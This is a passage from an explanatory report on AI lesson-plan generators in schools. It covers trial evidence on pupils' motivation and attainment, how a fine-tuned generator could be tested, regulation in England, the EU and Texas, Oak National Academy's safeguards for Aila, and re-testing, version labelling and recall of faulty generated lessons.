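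How much teachers used the tools may matter more. Suppose lessons planned with Aila were dull enough to lower pupils' motivation in them by half a standard deviation. If pupils judge a course by the average of its lessons, using Aila for 7% of them would lower motivation by only 0.035 SD, which even a large trial would probably miss. The published accounts of the Turkish trial don't give a comparable share of lessons, but they report that 66% of conversations with the tool produced items such as teaching materials, homework and tests, while only 16% dealt with support such as help with misconceptions, differentiation or feedback.

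Sungu suspects that editing explains the difference between stronger and weaker teachers, with stronger teachers treating the AI's output as a first draft and weaker ones being more likely to use it as it is. The median conversation contained two prompts from the teacher, which fits this idea. However, the English teachers rarely refined their prompts either, and EEF reports that many teachers adapted Aila's lessons before using them. A teacher who asks for a worksheet once may still spend half an hour rewriting it in a word processor. Without the Turkish teachers' final materials, there is no way to check whether they edited less.

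This explanation would be worrying if it were right, because the English trials found the largest time savings among teachers with less confidence in their subject knowledge. Newer teachers also benefited more in the Aila trial. Poet and Aston warn that checking AI-generated material may be a bigger task for teachers who are less sure of their subject. A new teacher isn't necessarily a weak one, so the groups in the English and Turkish trials may not match. But some of the teachers who save the most time could be the ones whose pupils do worse. Newer teachers in Islamabad also valued Taleemabad's AI-drafted plans, but experts had reviewed every plan before teachers received it.

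### How acceptable documents can leave pupils bored

A science teacher might begin a lesson on sound by playing her guitar and asking why the thinnest string makes the highest note. An AI tool might then write her a new version that opens with a photograph of a guitar and the same question. Both plans could be clear, accurate and right for the age group. Her pupils would notice that the guitar was missing, but a reviewer might take off only one point for engagement, lowering the total from 16 out of 20 to 15. Even 20 lessons from each group would be far too few to detect such a small change reliably.

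Repetition makes the difference larger. The next week's lesson opens with a photograph of a candle and a question to discuss with a partner, and the one after that with a photograph of a bridge and another question. Each plan is acceptable on its own. NFER planned to show the panel only one lesson from each school where possible, so reviewers would have had little chance to notice a repeated formula that pupils would notice over ten weeks of these lessons. Sungu offers a similar explanation, that teachers who rely on AI-generated material lose their "personal voice" and their lessons become more uniform.

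The way a teacher prepares can also affect a lesson in ways that a panel scoring only the lesson plan would miss. Kirschner argues that choosing examples and anticipating misconceptions is how teachers come to understand the content and their pupils. If a pupil asks why a thick string can sometimes play a higher note than a thin one, a teacher who has done this work can show that shortening or tightening a string raises its note, while a teacher who downloaded the same plan that morning may have to move on without answering.

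These explanations are plausible, but the Turkish data can't confirm them. Researchers could test the first by giving a blind panel ten consecutive lessons from each teacher, rather than a single lesson, and asking the pupils to rate the same lessons. If the panel's ratings for variety predicted the pupils' motivation, uniform lessons would be a likely cause. Researchers could test the second by giving two groups of teachers identical plans and having only one group work through the explanations and likely questions beforehand.

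Ten weeks is also too short to show whether less motivated pupils later drop the subject, the kind of delayed harm Cahen warned about.

### What a trial of a fine-tuned generator would need to test

No published classroom trial appears to have tested a fine-tuned lesson generator against ordinary lessons or the same model without fine-tuning. NFER's trial of Aila, published in October 2026, is the newest of the three trials and did not test this either.

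Fine-tuning could lead to better or worse results than those found in Turkey. If pupils of weaker teachers did badly because those teachers used poor drafts unchanged, a generator that wrote better drafts would reduce the harm. A current general model might do the same, since both ChatGPT 3.5 and GPT-4o are now old. But if pupils lost interest because their lessons became too alike, training a model on one publisher's format could make lessons even more alike. Teachers might also think that more polished drafts need less editing.

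A useful trial would have three groups of teachers: one planning as usual, one using a general model, and one using the same model after fine-tuning. Both models would get identical prompts and retrieved documents. The researchers would collect the lessons as the model wrote them and as teachers taught them, to see how much each teacher changed them. They would also measure pupils' motivation and attainment before and after the trial.

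Comparing the two AI groups would probably be the hardest part, because fine-tuning is likely to make less difference than having an AI tool at all. If fine-tuning changed attainment by 0.05 SD, the trial would need about 480 classes per group, under the same assumptions that gave 100 per group for an effect of 0.11 SD.

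## Who decides that a generator is ready for schools, and who watches it afterwards?

No single body decides that a lesson generator is ready for schools. The developer chooses when to release it, and schools or districts choose whether to buy it. As of late 2026, official rules mostly cover pupils' safety and personal data. Some US states also check teaching quality, but Texas, for example, designed its procedure for materials that stay the same between reviews, while a generator writes something new for every request.

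That leaves most judgements about teaching quality to the developer, who has a reason to release the product, and the teacher, who sees only a few of its lessons.

### Who can stop a bad generator

| Who | Power | What they can see | What they often lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Delay the release, withdraw the product or return to an older version | The model, training data, test results and reports from all schools | Independence, and a view of the lessons in class |
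| Approval body | Refuse or remove approval | The material a publisher submits | The lessons the generator will write later |
| School or district | Refuse to buy, or end the contract | The contract, privacy documents and local complaints | Details of the model and evidence that it works |
| Teacher | Reject or correct a lesson | The lesson and the class | Time, and other teachers' lessons for comparison |

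Districts may know very little about what they are buying. EdReports' *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026) examined what 10 curriculum and education technology companies had published about their AI products. Only one cited outside evidence of how its AI tool affected students' results. Some advertised a new AI version on a page that displayed research on an older product. If a maths textbook raised scores in a 2019 trial and its publisher added a worksheet generator in 2026, the trial is no evidence about the worksheets.

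Most of the product pages implied that the company had its own AI, but privacy policies or technical documents sometimes revealed a licensed model. Few companies disclose whether they fine-tune such a model or only add restrictions, so a district often can't tell whether it is buying a fine-tuned generator. Ten companies are a small sample, and a company may tell a buyer more than it publishes.

If teachers sign up for a generator themselves, it may reach classrooms without anyone else checking it, and the district would have no chance to reject it.

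### Rules on safety and data

In England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out product safety standards for developers and suppliers. The standards cover tools that produce lesson plans, but some of the strictest parts apply only to products that pupils use. These include filtering harmful content, alerting staff and protecting pupils' mental health. For a generator that only teachers use, the relevant standards are those on security, data protection, intellectual property, testing, governance and manipulation.

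A few of the Department's standards concern quality. Products should "consistently perform as intended", suppliers should have evidence for their claims, and a product's output shouldn't convey unjustified confidence. But the Department sets no limit on wrong answer keys and doesn't ask for evidence that pupils learn from the lessons. The standards don't include an approval process, so a school has to judge for itself whether a product meets them.

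Under one of the standards, a developer may not use teachers' work to fine-tune a model for commercial purposes without the copyright owner's permission. The Department notes that the owner is likely to be the teacher's employer. A company that wants to train its generator on teachers' corrections may therefore need permission from the school as well as the teacher.

The EU's AI Act sets stricter requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. In education, these are systems for deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing which level of education suits someone, and detecting cheating in tests. A tool that helps a teacher write an ordinary lesson does none of these things.

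The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems* (2026) support this reading. They limit the second category to evaluations that count towards a grade, qualification or similar decision, and exclude tools that give pupils feedback or adjust the difficulty of course materials as they learn. A generator of lessons and practice quizzes is therefore probably not high-risk. This is an inference, because none of the Commission's examples for evaluating pupils is a lesson generator. The Commission's separate advice for educators, *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data* (2026), lists lesson planning among the uses that support teachers, and lists grading and admissions as high-risk.

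It is less clear whether a tool that writes exams is high-risk. The Commission puts a tool that checks a teacher's finished exam for errors in the high-risk category, but exempts it because it doesn't change the exam's core content or difficulty. A generator that writes the exam determines both, so its developer couldn't claim an exemption on those grounds. The generator might still fall outside the category because it doesn't evaluate anyone's answers. If it also marks quizzes that count towards a final grade, it would probably be high-risk.

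The high-risk duties for education start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system already in use by then generally has to meet these duties only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. The Commission's guidelines could still change, and they will not be binding even in their final form, according to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte.

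Developers of AI systems that generate text already have a separate duty to mark the output as AI-generated. Those with products on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. A teacher can use the mark to identify a worksheet as AI-generated, but not to check whether its answers are right.

### Rules on teaching quality

US federal law bars the Department of Education from controlling what schools teach. In guidance from July 2025, the department allowed schools to spend federal grants on AI-based teaching materials, but it didn't set up a review of their quality, which leaves that review to states and districts.

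The Texas Education Agency's *State Review and Approval of Instructional Materials* (2026) sets out a formal procedure. Panels review materials for quality and suitability, the public has 60 days to comment, and the State Board of Education votes. Approved materials must be free of factual errors, including any error that "would interfere with student learning", such as a wrong answer key.

The rules also cover updates to approved content. A publisher must explain why it wants the change and submit a sample, which the agency posts online for at least 30 days, or 60 for a new edition. Schools can't receive the update until the Board approves it. If a publisher skips this step, the Board can impose penalties or remove the product from the approved list. Districts can no longer spend certain state funds on new purchases of a removed product.

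These rules don't mention AI. They cover online products "for which all users receive the same updates", whereas a generator may give every teacher a different lesson. A publisher could submit a fixed collection of generated lessons that it had checked and stored, because the reviewers would read exactly what schools would get, but it couldn't submit lessons that its generator hadn't written yet. Texas could treat each new model as an update, but if a developer changed its model every month, the next version would be ready before the Board had approved the last.

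EdReports hasn't found a way to review generators either. Its researchers found no quality review of AI features comparable to existing curriculum reviews, and EdReports is still studying which of its own criteria apply when software can change the material. It hasn't said in its report whether it would accept a fixed programme that a publisher wrote with AI, though its reviewers could presumably read one like any other programme. An EdReports review takes an average of 100 hours, so repeating it every time a generator's model is updated would take a lot of reviewers' time.

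EdReports notes that Common Sense Media, which had rated more than 2,800 education products for their learning potential, paused this work in January 2026 to concentrate on AI's risks to children. Newer programmes from Boston University and the US education organisation Accelerate pair developers with outside researchers to study whether AI tools help pupils learn, but these programmes don't yet give districts enough evidence to compare products.

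### What Oak publishes about Aila

Oak National Academy publishes details that few of the companies in EdReports' survey disclose. Its transparency record for Aila gives the exact version of GPT-4o in use in December 2024. It also lists Oak's privacy and equality assessments, an independent security test and a form for teachers to appeal if the software blocks a lesson.

Oak National Academy's *AI Safety Policy* (2025) describes how Oak checked Aila before and after release. Before launch, staff tested the safeguards on material with known classifications, and outside organisations tried to trick Aila into producing prohibited content. Now one filter checks for malicious requests, and the model that screens the finished text isn't given the teacher's request. Staff review a log of safety incidents, and the results go to Oak's board. Oak planned to review the policy every six months and after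 any major update to its tools.

Searle's *Building AI that’s safe for the classroom* (2025) reports that the screening model stops toxic lessons and flags some others, such as those on discrimination, which then come with guidance for the teacher. Oak also planned to block topics that need complete accuracy, such as first aid, because it judged that AI couldn't write about them reliably.

After launch, Oak analysed more than 10,000 lessons that users had created. It found problems with lessons on events too recent for the model's training data, such as the 2024 US election, and on topics that schools teach outside the national curriculum. Oak had based its earlier tests on its own existing lessons, which probably included few examples of either.

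These checks are mostly about safety, so Oak relies on its judge model, its own staff and teachers' reports to find errors such as a wrong answer key. In the policy, Oak calls teachers the "final gatekeepers" and tells them to review everything before use. However, in *Choosing AI for your school?*, written for Oak, Urquhart (2026) acknowledges that non-specialists and new teachers may not notice errors. The policy doesn't give an error rate at which Oak would delay an update or withdraw Aila.

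Oak judges its own compliance with the government's standards. Clark (2025), in *Looking for an AI tool you can trust for use in education?*, reports that Aila exceeded an earlier version of those standards. Oak had helped to shape that version, and the Department for Education funds Oak, so the report is weaker evidence than an independent audit.

### Testing again after a change

Suppose a generated quiz includes the question "A £100 coat goes up by 10%, then down by 10%. What does it cost now?" The answer key correctly gives £99, because 10% of £110 is £11. The developer then fine-tunes the model on a new batch of worksheets, without intending to change how it handles percentages, and the new version's key gives £100.

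A new base model could introduce the same mistake. A revised rubric can also change the lessons. If it rewards real-life examples, training may lead the generator to add a story about a shop and cut the step that explains the £11. Scores from the old and new rubrics also aren't comparable, because a lesson that scores 2.5 on the new rubric might be worse than one that scored 2.4 on the old one. To compare the two versions of the generator, the developer has to score lessons from both with the same rubric.

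Several controls could catch these problems, but few of them appear to be in use for teaching quality.

| Control | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Safety tests of each new version | Expected under England's standards |
| Quality tests with a judge model | In use at Oak |
| Specialists' checks of a fixed set of requests | Proposal |
| Version label on every lesson | Proposal |
| Route for reporting errors | In use at Oak; expected for safety problems under England's standards |
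| Recall of affected lessons | Proposal |

A re-test on saved requests, like the one after a pilot, should cover different subjects, ages and needs. Suppose the old and new versions each write lessons for the same 200 requests, and specialists find serious errors in 14 of the old lessons and 24 of the new ones. If the two sets of lessons were unrelated samples, chance could easily explain the difference.

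Testing both versions on the same requests gives the developer more information. Suppose 12 requests produced errors in both versions, two only in the old version, and 12 only in the new one. Only the 14 requests where the versions differed help to compare them. If the update made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to two would happen about 1.3% of the time, so the developer should investigate before releasing the new version.

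The main demand is on specialists' time. At 15 minutes a lesson, they need 100 hours to check 400 lessons. Reusing the old version's results halves that time, but the specialists then know that every lesson they check comes from the new version.

A developer that rents a model from another company must also know when the model changes. Choosing a dated version, as Oak did, gives the developer time to test a replacement, but the owner may eventually withdraw the old version. A developer that fine-tuned the old version would then have to fine-tune and test the replacement.

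### Version labels and recalls

When a teacher reports that the coat costs £99, the developer can correct that worksheet. To find other worksheets with the same mistake, it needs to know which version of the generator produced each lesson. A short code at the bottom of the page could identify the model, the fine-tuning data, the instructions and any lesson the generator retrieved. 1EdTech's *AI-Generated Content Best Practices*, guidance from an education technology standards group, recommends keeping records of where AI-generated content came from and how people used it. Printing the code is easy, but the developer also has to store the records securely and keep them for as long as schools use the lessons.

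Suppose the faulty version wrote 40,000 lessons, and a search finds 500 that include percentage changes. At three minutes each, a specialist can check their answer keys in 25 hours. If 80 are wrong, the developer can send the teachers who received them a corrected page and an explanation of the misconception. If the lessons had no version labels and six versions had written similar numbers of them, the specialist would have to check lessons from all six, which would take about 150 hours.

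A recall notice would reach only the teachers who generated the lessons. A colleague with a photocopy wouldn't receive it, but she could check the code printed on the copy against a list of recalled lessons if the developer published one. Pupils who had already learned the wrong method would still need extra teaching.

The developer also has to decide which errors justify a recall. Teachers who receive a notice about every spelling mistake may stop reading the notices, so the developer could correct minor errors without one and notify teachers only about wrong answers, false explanations or unsafe activities. The developer should set this threshold in advance, as with the rule for stopping a pilot.
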